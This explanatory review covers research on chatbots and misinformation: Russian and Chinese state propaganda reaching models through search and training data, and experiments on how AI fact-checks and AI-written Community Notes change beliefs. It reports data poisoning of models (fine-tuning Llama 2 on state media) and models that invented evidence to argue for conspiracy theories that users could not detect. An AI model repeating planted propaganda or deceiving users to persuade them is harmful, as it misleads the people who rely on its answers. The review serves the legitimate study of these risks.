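Alyukov and colleagues think that chatbots cite the Pravda network mainly because of data voids, subjects that few reliable pages cover. Their best evidence is that the citations varied with the prompt. Chatbots cited the network in 20 of the 160 answers to five prompts that closely followed obscure Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia, and in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts. They cited it in none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims.

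Most of these citations did no obvious harm. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, four used it to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source, and the rest treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Counts of citations can exaggerate the problem, because a chatbot may cite a propaganda site in order to reject what it says. This caution applies to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, which found that major chatbots cited propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. NPR also found that AI answers and ordinary search results linked to state-aligned sites at mostly similar rates.

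Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming worked, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. They add that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure stories, while Pravda copies nearly everything. The first argument is reasonable for search results, but we can't tell from links whether Pravda's text has entered training data. The second is weaker, because a network that copies everything will also fill the voids, even if it doesn't target them.

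A propagandist can also create a data void by inventing a detail. In January 2025 Russian state media reported that a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike while training Ukrainian forces. No such instructor existed, so no reliable outlet had written about him, and a search for his name and the strike would return little except the false story. Sadeghi reports that several chatbots repeated it, along with claims that Ukraine's president had bought a superyacht called My Legacy with stolen aid. By contrast, when NewsGuard asked about the massacre at Bucha, which reporters had covered at length, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia.

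NewsGuard and its critics therefore largely agree about when chatbots fail, but disagree about how often it happens and whether anyone planned it. On intent, Sadeghi quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow who is best known for a different set of sites, which pose as American local newspapers. Dougan told a conference in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Alyukov and colleagues point out that propagandists exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

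Scarcity of coverage doesn't explain everything either. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined when chatbots cite Russian state media. According to Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russian politics, questions about NATO and peace talks produced pro-Kremlin links far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees, even though journalists write about NATO constantly. Russian outlets are an obvious source for Russia's position on a peace deal, though, so some of those links may have been appropriate.

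Blocking the Pravda sites seems to help only a little. When NewsGuard repeated its test in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing them but still repeated the stories, now with links to other propaganda outlets. A chatbot's good result also may not last. NewsGuard reported that Claude gave false information in 3 of 45 answers in the May 2025 test and never cited Pravda, but did worse in spring 2026. One of the claims in the later audit was that Human Rights Watch had counted 450 Ukrainians a month dying while crossing the Tisza River to avoid the draft. Decode39, an Italian news site, reports that 11 Pravda sites had spread the story and that the network had grown to nearly 300 sites. Ukrainian officials put deaths on all the country's borders at 70.

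### Mandarin and English

The pages available to a chatbot depend partly on the language of the question. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims favorable to China, half of them about Taiwan. It asked each chatbot a neutral and a leading question about every claim in both Mandarin and English, for a total of 220 answers per language. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of their Mandarin answers and 24% of their English ones.

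| Subject of the claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

The subject made at least as much difference as the language. Asking about Taiwan instead of the West raised the rate by 18 points in English and 13 in Mandarin. Asking in Mandarin instead of English raised it by 10 points for the West and 5 for Taiwan. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report little local news from Taiwan, so Chinese state media supply most of the pages. This gap, known as a data void, also affects people who ask in English.

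One claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president. When asked about it in English, the French company Mistral's chatbot answered that there was "no credible, widely reported evidence" of the petition. In Mandarin, it answered that the claim was true and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. Microsoft's Copilot cited an English-language site that the French government has linked to employees of Chinese state media.

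The gap between the languages is based on only ten claims. Meta AI gave two false answers in English (10%) and five in Mandarin (25%), while ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin.

Where a chatbot was built also matters, partly because it affects whether the chatbot answers at all. A second NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, so they weren't necessarily telling falsehoods twice as often.

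NewsGuard warns that Western businesses adopting cheap Chinese models are taking on this weakness. That may be true, but the audit tested chatbots, and a company that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it and connect it to its own sources. Some evidence suggests that such changes matter more than a model's country of origin. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four open-weight models that developers had adapted from one base model for different language communities. They asked the models about ten disputed stories of the war in Ukraine, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The training text, the languages it covered and the format of the question affected the answers more than the model's supposed cultural origin.

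### State media in the training data

NewsGuard attributes the gap between Mandarin and English to the sources that chatbots use, but its audit can't separate the effects of pages found in a search from those of text learned in training. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examined training directly, using China as its main case.

The researchers first looked for state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, a large public collection of training text. They compared five-word sequences and found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models could complete 3–10% of distinctive state-media phrases when given the first half, which suggests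 they had learned from similar text.

To test whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open-weight model, extra training on state-coordinated articles. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's. If the extra training had made no difference, the figure would have been about half. Some of the effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

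Commercial models showed the expected pattern. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese answer more favorable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of cases. The difference was greater in larger models, so increasing model size is unlikely to remove it. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were also more favorable to the government where the press was less free, though this comparison can't establish the cause.

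The study measured how favorable the answers were, and a favorable answer can be accurate. Favorability still matters for checking, because people often ask whether an official lied or a policy failed. China's state media wrote for human readers for decades before anyone trained a chatbot on their articles, so a government can influence a model this way without trying to. That influence can last long after a search engine has dropped a false page.

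### What published fact-checks do

Accurate articles enter models in the same ways. According to NPR, Morgan Wack, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that fact-checks in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. The preprint *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports the test, which collected 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabricated stories from eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers and repeated it in 3%. The other 16% would have left the reader unsure.

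The models rejected a story 93% of the time when at least one certified fact-checking organization had debunked it, and 76% of the time when none had. Part of this difference may arise because fact-checkers tend to pick prominent claims that reporters and officials also write about, so the models might have done better on those stories anyway. An exploratory analysis gives some support for a direct effect of the fact-checks, since the models' answers used vocabulary particular to corrections published before their training ended.

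NewsGuard reports an even stronger effect from a filter it sells to AI developers. According to its *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, the filter replaced Pravda articles with the company's own debunks, and the models then corrected the false stories. The debunks were the only material the models received on those stories. As in the PolitiFact experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, the models mainly had to use a correction that a person had already written.

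### If fact-checkers lose funding

Human fact-checkers produce very little compared with the number of questions people ask. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) counts more than 400 fact-checking organizations worldwide and gives a 2021 estimate that they publish about 110,000 fact-checks a year. PolitiFact took 17 years to publish the roughly 25,000 fact-checks in DeVerna and colleagues' archive. In roughly seven months of 2025, the Grok and Perplexity bots on X received about 15 times as many requests as the estimated yearly number of fact-checks worldwide, though many of those requests must have concerned the same claims.

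Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop paying fact-checkers in the United States to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram, and would have users write community notes instead. It ended the fact-checking program there that April. Research from France suggests that such programs do some good on the platform itself. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* describes a working paper on 944 false stories reviewed by the French news agency AFP. Meta's program could reduce the reach of false posts, and part of the reduction may have come from users changing their behavior rather than from Facebook showing the posts to fewer people.

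The preprint's figures give a rough idea of what chatbots would lose if fact-checkers did less. If a share c of fabricated stories has a fact-check, and the whole difference between 93% and 76% comes from the fact-checks, then the models' average rejection rate is

rejection rate = 76% + 17% × c

The overall rate of 81% implies that about 30% of the stories had been fact-checked. Halving that share would lower the average to about 78.5%, and ending fact-checks would lower it to 76%. The drop is small because most of these stories never had a fact-check and the models usually rejected them anyway. Ordinary journalism would still supply evidence, unless it lost its funding too.

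The loss would be larger than average on the stories that no longer got a fact-check, where rejections would fall by 17 points. The formula also assumes that models have had time to train on the corrections. For a new rumor, the first correction may be the only reliable page a search can find. It can then improve the answers of several chatbots for everyone who asks. But the organization that paid for the fact-check earns little from those answers, since few people click through to the source.

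## What people believe after reading a model's fact-check

A chatbot's correct answer corrects a false belief only if the person asks for it, reads it and trusts it enough to change their mind. Suppose that half the people who believe a false story ask a chatbot about it, that 90% of the answers are correct, and that half the people who get a correct answer accept it. The chatbot then corrects 22.5% of the believers. A chatbot that never made a mistake would correct 25%, so getting more believers to ask, or to trust the answers, would help far more than making the answers more accurate.

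People can also trust a wrong answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*). The crowdworkers checked claims more efficiently with the explanations, but the explanations stopped helping when they were convincingly wrong.

### Forty headlines and ChatGPT 3.5

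The most discouraging result comes from the team that later tested models on PolitiFact's claims. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 real political headlines. Half were true and half false, and each half contained as many headlines favorable to Democrats as to Republicans. One group of participants said whether they believed each headline, and another whether they would share it. Within each group, participants saw one of four versions:

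- the headlines alone (the control condition);
- the headlines with ChatGPT's answer below each one;
- the headlines with a button that revealed ChatGPT's answer;
- the headlines with a fact-check written by a person.

The researchers told ChatGPT 3.5 that they had seen the claim somewhere and asked whether it was likely to be true. They then sorted its answers by verdict.

| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
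|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its answers didn't improve participants' discernment between true and false ones. Compared with the control condition, discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw every answer (95% confidence interval from 10.0 lower to 0.9 higher) and 0.3 points lower among those given the button. Neither difference was significant, and the results for sharing were similar. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 points for sharing.

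This doesn't show that people prefer human fact-checkers. One of the researchers wrote the human checks, which always gave a clear and correct verdict and said whether the publisher was trustworthy. Most of their benefit came from increasing the share of people who believed true headlines, by 15.6 percentage points. ChatGPT had confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines. The researchers also collected the data for the human condition a year after the rest, at reviewers' request.

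The researchers also analyzed each kind of verdict separately, though they hadn't planned to in advance. When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 points. When its verdict on a false headline was uncertain, belief in the headline rose by 9.1 points. Weighted by the number of headlines, these two effects account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point fall in discernment. One clear benefit was that people were 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed.

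The wording of ChatGPT's unsure answers may explain why they increased belief. ChatGPT often replied that something was possible but that it had no information about it, and a reader who already leans toward a claim can take "possible" as mild support.

ChatGPT's errors don't fully explain the results, because even its 18 correct warnings didn't significantly reduce belief in the false headlines. But the human checks reduced belief in false headlines by only about 2.4 points, so this weakness wasn't specific to AI.

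Among people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a few. Participants were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline if they had opened ChatGPT's correct warning about it than if they had not. The warning probably didn't cause this. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that people may have formed an opinion first, then opened the answer to confirm it or to see whether the AI was wrong. Because participants chose which answers to open, the comparison can't separate the effect of reading a warning from the reasons for opening it.

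The researchers collected the answers by March 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. The fact-checks' lack of average benefit depends on that model's particular mix of errors, above all its failure to confirm true headlines. People believed true news less after a wrong verdict, and because this finding is about readers, it applies whenever a newer model makes the same mistake.

### A newer model with web search

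He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, ran a similar test with GPT 5.1 and live web search. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale before and after discussing each one with a chatbot. The researchers built a left-leaning chatbot and a right-leaning one. Each searched only outlets on its own side, plus fact-checking sites such as Snopes, which both had to cite where possible. In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots, and in the second, 293 people chose one.

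The chatbots correctly labeled 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headlines were true.

| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

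A wrong verdict on a true headline therefore did about as much harm as a right one did good. If a share a of the chatbot's definite verdicts is right, the average effect is zero when

a × gain from a right verdict = (1 − a) × loss from a wrong verdict

For true headlines in the first study, this gives a break-even point of a = 0.96 / (0.93 + 0.96), or 51%. For false headlines, it is 37%. GPT 5.1's accuracy was well above both. In the earlier experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 gave a definite verdict on seven true headlines and was right about three, or 43%, which is below the 51% break-even point. The two experiments used different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that their results differ mainly because the newer model was right more often.

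Based on the same figures, if people checked all their news, nearly all the improvement would probably come from confirming accurate stories, even though the chatbot would wrongly reject some of them. If 50 of 1,000 items were false, a chatbot that was right about 85% of the true items and 90% of the false ones, and wrong about the rest, would reject about 140 true stories. Trust in the true items would still rise by a total of about 614 points, while trust in the false ones would fall by about 33.

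"Unverifiable" verdicts had less consistent effects. For true headlines, the average effect was negative in the first study and positive in the second. The verdicts reduced trust in false headlines in both studies, whereas ChatGPT 3.5's unsure answers had increased belief in them. A one-word label at the top of an answer probably sounds more like a warning than a sentence about what is possible.

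The results have two weaknesses. First, no comparison group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from being asked again or from wanting to give the expected answer. Second, the false headlines came from fact-checking sites that the chatbots could find and cite. A chatbot would be wrong more often about a new rumor, and participants did not reliably ignore wrong answers.

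In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues also found that fact-checks from language models made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. This is consistent with their finding that the bots agree with fact-checkers only moderately often, because a checker that makes mistakes can still improve beliefs on average.

### Partisan trust

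When Renault and colleagues told participants which model had written a fact-check, reactions to Grok's differed by party, while reactions to Perplexity's did not. Grok comes from xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk, an ally of President Trump. On X, people who ask Grok for fact-checks are also much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true for Perplexity.

Political slant mattered much less in the experiment by He and colleagues. Both chatbots changed how much people on the other side trusted headlines. The main exception was that trust in true but unwelcome headlines rose less when a chatbot from the opposing side confirmed them. Participants could roughly tell each chatbot's slant, but they may have reacted less strongly than people did to Grok because neither chatbot had a famous owner they already liked or disliked.

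When people could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals still picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The two were about equally accurate in this experiment, so the choice did little harm. It could do more harm if people picked a chatbot that shared their politics but was often wrong.

Political attacks can also weaken a checker that would otherwise work. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They defined a misconception as a view most academic economists reject, and instructed the model to persuade each person while staying truthful.

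Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was 28% less than the 1.20-point drop among participants who saw no warning. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, the warning lowered the share who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%.

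The transcripts suggest that the warning made people argue more rather than stop listening. Warned participants were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. Outside the experiment, someone who hears that a chatbot favors the other party can choose never to use it, and the 28% doesn't include that loss.

The word "AI" alone, without a brand name, may reassure people. The LSE USAPP blog's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans used a simulated social media feed containing posts that endorsed real statements by Trump. The article presents AI fact-checks as promising for this group, even though Republican politicians have often called human fact-checkers biased.

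### Prior beliefs

People also judge a correction by what they already think about the subject. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies conducted in 2023 with 1,372 Americans. Everyone read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to its lowest level in 50 years. They then read a correction, attributed to an automated fact-checker, that said gun ownership hadn't changed.

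In the first study, participants expected such a system to be about 70% accurate on average, but individual estimates ranged from 0% to 100%. After the correction, people who were liberal or favored gun control still believed the claim more than others did. In the second study, the researchers told some participants that the system was 67% accurate and others that it was 97%. The higher figure reduced belief in the claim by about half a point on a seven-point scale and weakened the influence of prior views by about a third.

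Some of that influence would be reasonable even for a completely unbiased person. If someone thinks a claim has probability b of being true, and a checker that is right with probability q calls it false, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

b(1 − q) / (b(1 − q) + (1 − b)q)

Suppose one reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, another thinks 40%, and a model then labels it false. If the model is 67% accurate, they should end up at 66% and 25%, about as far apart as before. If it is 97% accurate, they should end up at 11% and 2%. Readers who start out disagreeing should therefore end up close together only if the checker is highly accurate.

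In the experiment, the 97% figure had a much smaller effect than that. Participants may not have believed it, since they rated the more accurate system 4.99 out of 7 for reliability and the other 4.53. The studies used only one claim and had no group that read it without a correction, so they can show how prior views affect people's response to a correction, but not how much the correction helped.

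### Conversations about conspiracy theories

A chatbot can respond to a person's particular reasons for believing something, whereas a fact-check label or paragraph gives everyone the same evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and their evidence for it, to GPT-4 Turbo, which then argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later.

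According to Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from* page, conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and also reduced belief in unrelated ones that were not discussed. Nieman Lab reports that the conversations worked on people who strongly distrust AI. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

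Two later experiments tested whether the effect depends on people knowing that they are talking to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people talk with GPT-4o. They told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert", but the label made no significant difference. Belief fell by 10 points on a 100-point scale for conspiracy theories and by 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience.

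*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and rose by 0.8 points in a control group. Participants who thought the chatbot was a person, such as a journalist or a student, lowered their confidence by 5.9 points more than those who knew it was an AI. In the AI group, 12% went from believing the theory to doubting it, compared with fewer than 1% in the control group.

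Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, the opposite of what Ballot and colleagues had expected. The researchers suggest that people have become warier of chatbots over time, and that the source matters more on a personal subject such as health. The design may also have contributed. In the earlier experiment, the word "expert" was ambiguous, and only 45% of the people who saw it clearly described a human afterwards. In the COVID-19 experiment, the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a person. Those people may have been harder to persuade, although they resembled the remaining participants in initial belief, age and education.

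A chatbot that openly identifies itself as an AI can change some minds on difficult subjects. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found this in a study of 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory (*Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*). *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports a similar effect in a small social network built for an experiment. Participants who received personalized replies from a model moved 0.35 points toward the correct rating, compared with 0.10 points in the control group.

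### The same models arguing for and against

A chatbot that can talk people out of a false belief may be able to talk them into one just as easily. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested both in four studies with 3,996 Americans. This paper comes closest to directly comparing the two uses, because the same models argued both sides to similar groups of people.

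Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In most of the studies, they allowed the model to invent evidence. In a separate check, 91% of the theories were rated false. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes.

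| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, GPT-4o did not change people's beliefs significantly more when it argued against the theory than when it argued for it. But very large changes were more common in the accurate direction. In the first study, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference. With them in place, GPT-4o still tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

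Participants couldn't tell from the conversation that the model was misleading them. In the first study, they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, and their trust in AI rose more. So a user's satisfaction is not a reliable sign that a chatbot told the truth.

#### Requiring accuracy

Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and left its corrective effect about the same. The share of false claims in the misleading conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of those conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as before.

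Some of the effect remained because a model can mislead with true statements, for example by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would find little to correct.

A developer can build in similar limits. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where the researchers had instructed it to, and in most of the others it argued against the theory. Among people assigned to hear the case in favor, belief fell by 14 points on average. The other three models in that study usually followed the instruction. Such limits protect people who use an honest provider's chatbot, but a propagandist can remove them from an open-weight model.

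With the standard GPT-4o, one misleading conversation roughly cancels one corrective conversation with a similar person. With the accuracy instruction, it takes about 2.4 misleading conversations to cancel a corrective one. The balance therefore depends heavily on how many of each kind take place. A company with millions of users already has people asking its chatbot questions, while a propagandist has to persuade strangers to spend several minutes with one. That advantage would disappear if a major provider instructed its own chatbot to mislead.

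#### Durability and sharing

The misleading effect was easy to reverse. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told everyone who had heard its case that it might have lied, and then had another chatbot rebut its false claims. In the first study, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

The researchers corrected all participants before they left, so it is unknown how long the effect would have lasted without a correction. By contrast, Costello and colleagues still found the corrective effect after two months in the 2024 study. Outside a laboratory, few people who hear a false story from a chatbot will immediately receive a rebuttal written for that conversation.

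Accurate information also changed what people were willing to post more than misinformation did. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in support rose by only about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about spreading a claim than about privately believing it. If so, a misleading chatbot would harm its users more than their followers.

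### Who asks without being paid to

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers paid people and required them to read the fact-check or talk to the chatbot. People who finish a study may also differ from those who drop out. Boissin and colleagues recruited 8,274 people, of whom 1,997 finished the study and 955 met the conditions for the analysis. The results show how beliefs change among participants, and the effect on a whole population must be smaller. If one believer in 20 has such a conversation and lowers their belief by 12 points, average belief among all believers falls by 0.6 points. The effect of misleading chatbots and written propaganda is also limited by how many people engage with them.

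People who request a fact-check unprompted also have motives that the experiments mostly leave out. Renault and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans on X were both more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. A Democrat who asks about one of these posts may already doubt it and want support in an argument, in which case even a correct answer changes little. A Republican may sincerely want to know, or may expect the bot to agree. Some of the requests in the study were jokes.

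When Costello and colleagues combined their four studies, they found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade. Political views made no clear difference. Trust therefore increases both the benefit of a good checker and the harm from a deceptive one, and frequent users may change their minds less than the laboratory averages suggest.

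Relying on AI to check facts may also do harm that short experiments miss. Conner-Simons, in *MIT study finds reliance on AI for news verification weakens users' own*, reports that people who had relied on AI to verify facts became worse at detecting misinformation once they no longer had it. According to the same article, about a quarter of young American adults regularly use language models for news. People judge most of what they scroll past without asking anyone, so the loss would matter for anyone who doesn't check everything with an accurate chatbot.

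## Fact-checks written by AI for everyone on a platform

A chatbot's private answer helps only the person who asked for it, and the main limit on this kind of checking is that few people who believe a false claim ask about it. A correction under the post avoids this limit because it reaches everyone who sees the post from then on, including people who would never have thought to check it.

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 in which X users had tagged the chatbot Grok. Anyone could read Grok's replies, but they rarely reached people other than the user who had asked.

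If a correction shown to everyone on a platform is wrong, it can mislead all of them. In X's Community Notes, volunteers' ratings determine which notes the public sees, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

### From a flagged post to a displayed note

Community Notes began as a pilot in January 2021, with people writing all the notes. Since September 2025, members of the public have also been able to connect AI programs that write notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, so they are describing a system they run.

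1. Users flag a post. They can formally request a note, and X also counts indirect signs of doubt, such as a reply asking Grok whether the post is true. X sorts these posts into four feeds for AI writers. The smallest has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests, and the largest about 24,000, where a single indirect sign is enough.
2. Writers propose notes. People can write about any post at any time, while AI writers have to wait until a post appears in a feed. A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks of its links, its civility and how well it addresses claims without giving opinions. X then sets a daily limit that rises to 500 notes if raters like its work.
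3. Volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They can see which notes come from an AI.
4. An algorithm scores the ratings. If the score is high enough, X displays the note under the post. Raters reject some of the others, but most remain undecided because they never get enough suitable ratings.

Hobbyists and academics have used this access. Nathan Young reported in *World's First AI Community Note* that one early AI writer's notes received more than 700,000 views in three weeks. By mid-2026, 65 accounts had started the entry process, 32 had published a note for rating and 19 were still active.

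### The bridging algorithm

A majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. The bridging algorithm instead looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. It counts a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the formula that it fits to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

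The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, not from stated politics, and in practice the result closely matches political leaning. If only one side likes a note, the algorithm attributes most of its support to shared viewpoint, and little remains to count as helpfulness. X generally displays a note when its helpfulness score reaches 0.40 and it passes some further checks.

Suppose two notes each have 20 ratings, 16 of them helpful, and that both camps would give a typical note 0.2 on average.

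| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 8 of 10 | 16 of 16 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 8 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 80% | 80% |
| Helpfulness before adjustment | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Left-leaning and right-leaning raters both rate note A 0.6 above the typical note. Left-leaning raters rate note B 0.8 above the typical note, and right-leaning raters rate it 0.2 below. The algorithm counts the midpoint of note B's ratings, 0.3, as helpfulness and attributes the rest to viewpoint. Note B therefore scores too low to be displayed, even though it has as many helpful ratings as note A.

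The algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, as if each note had started with about nine ratings that showed no support. For a note with k ratings, the adjustment is roughly

final score = helpfulness × k / (k + 9)

Note A scores 0.60 × 20/29, or 0.41, so X displays it. With the same level of support from only 12 raters, it would score 0.34 and stay hidden. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note displayed, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated.

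### A field test of AI notes

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI system that wrote fact-checking notes on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was justified and, if so, wrote it. The system declined to write notes for 29% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 7% because it lacked evidence. It published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

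Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, which averaged about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Left-leaning raters favored the AI notes by nearly as much, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

X nevertheless displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. The AI writer could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes are visible for longer and get a more prominent position. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

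The adjustment for few ratings can reverse the ranking of two notes. Suppose that before adjustment, an AI note has a helpfulness of 0.56 and a human note has 0.50. With 22 ratings, the AI note scores 0.56 × 22/31, or 0.397, which is just below the threshold for display. With 51 ratings, the human note scores 0.50 × 51/60, or 0.425, so X displays it.

To compare notes more fairly, Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then ran the scoring algorithm again. Each note on a post then had the same raters, so later notes no longer had fewer ratings. In this smaller set of 13,721 ratings, the average score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes, a significant difference. The share that would qualify for display was 2.4% for AI notes and 1.9% for human notes, but this difference was not significant. Both shares were low because discarding most of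 the ratings lowered every score.

This method can't remove every effect of timing. Nobody knows which note each person read first, and someone who has learned the facts from one note may judge the next differently. The AI notes' advantage was also modest. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note got the higher rating in 54% of the rest.

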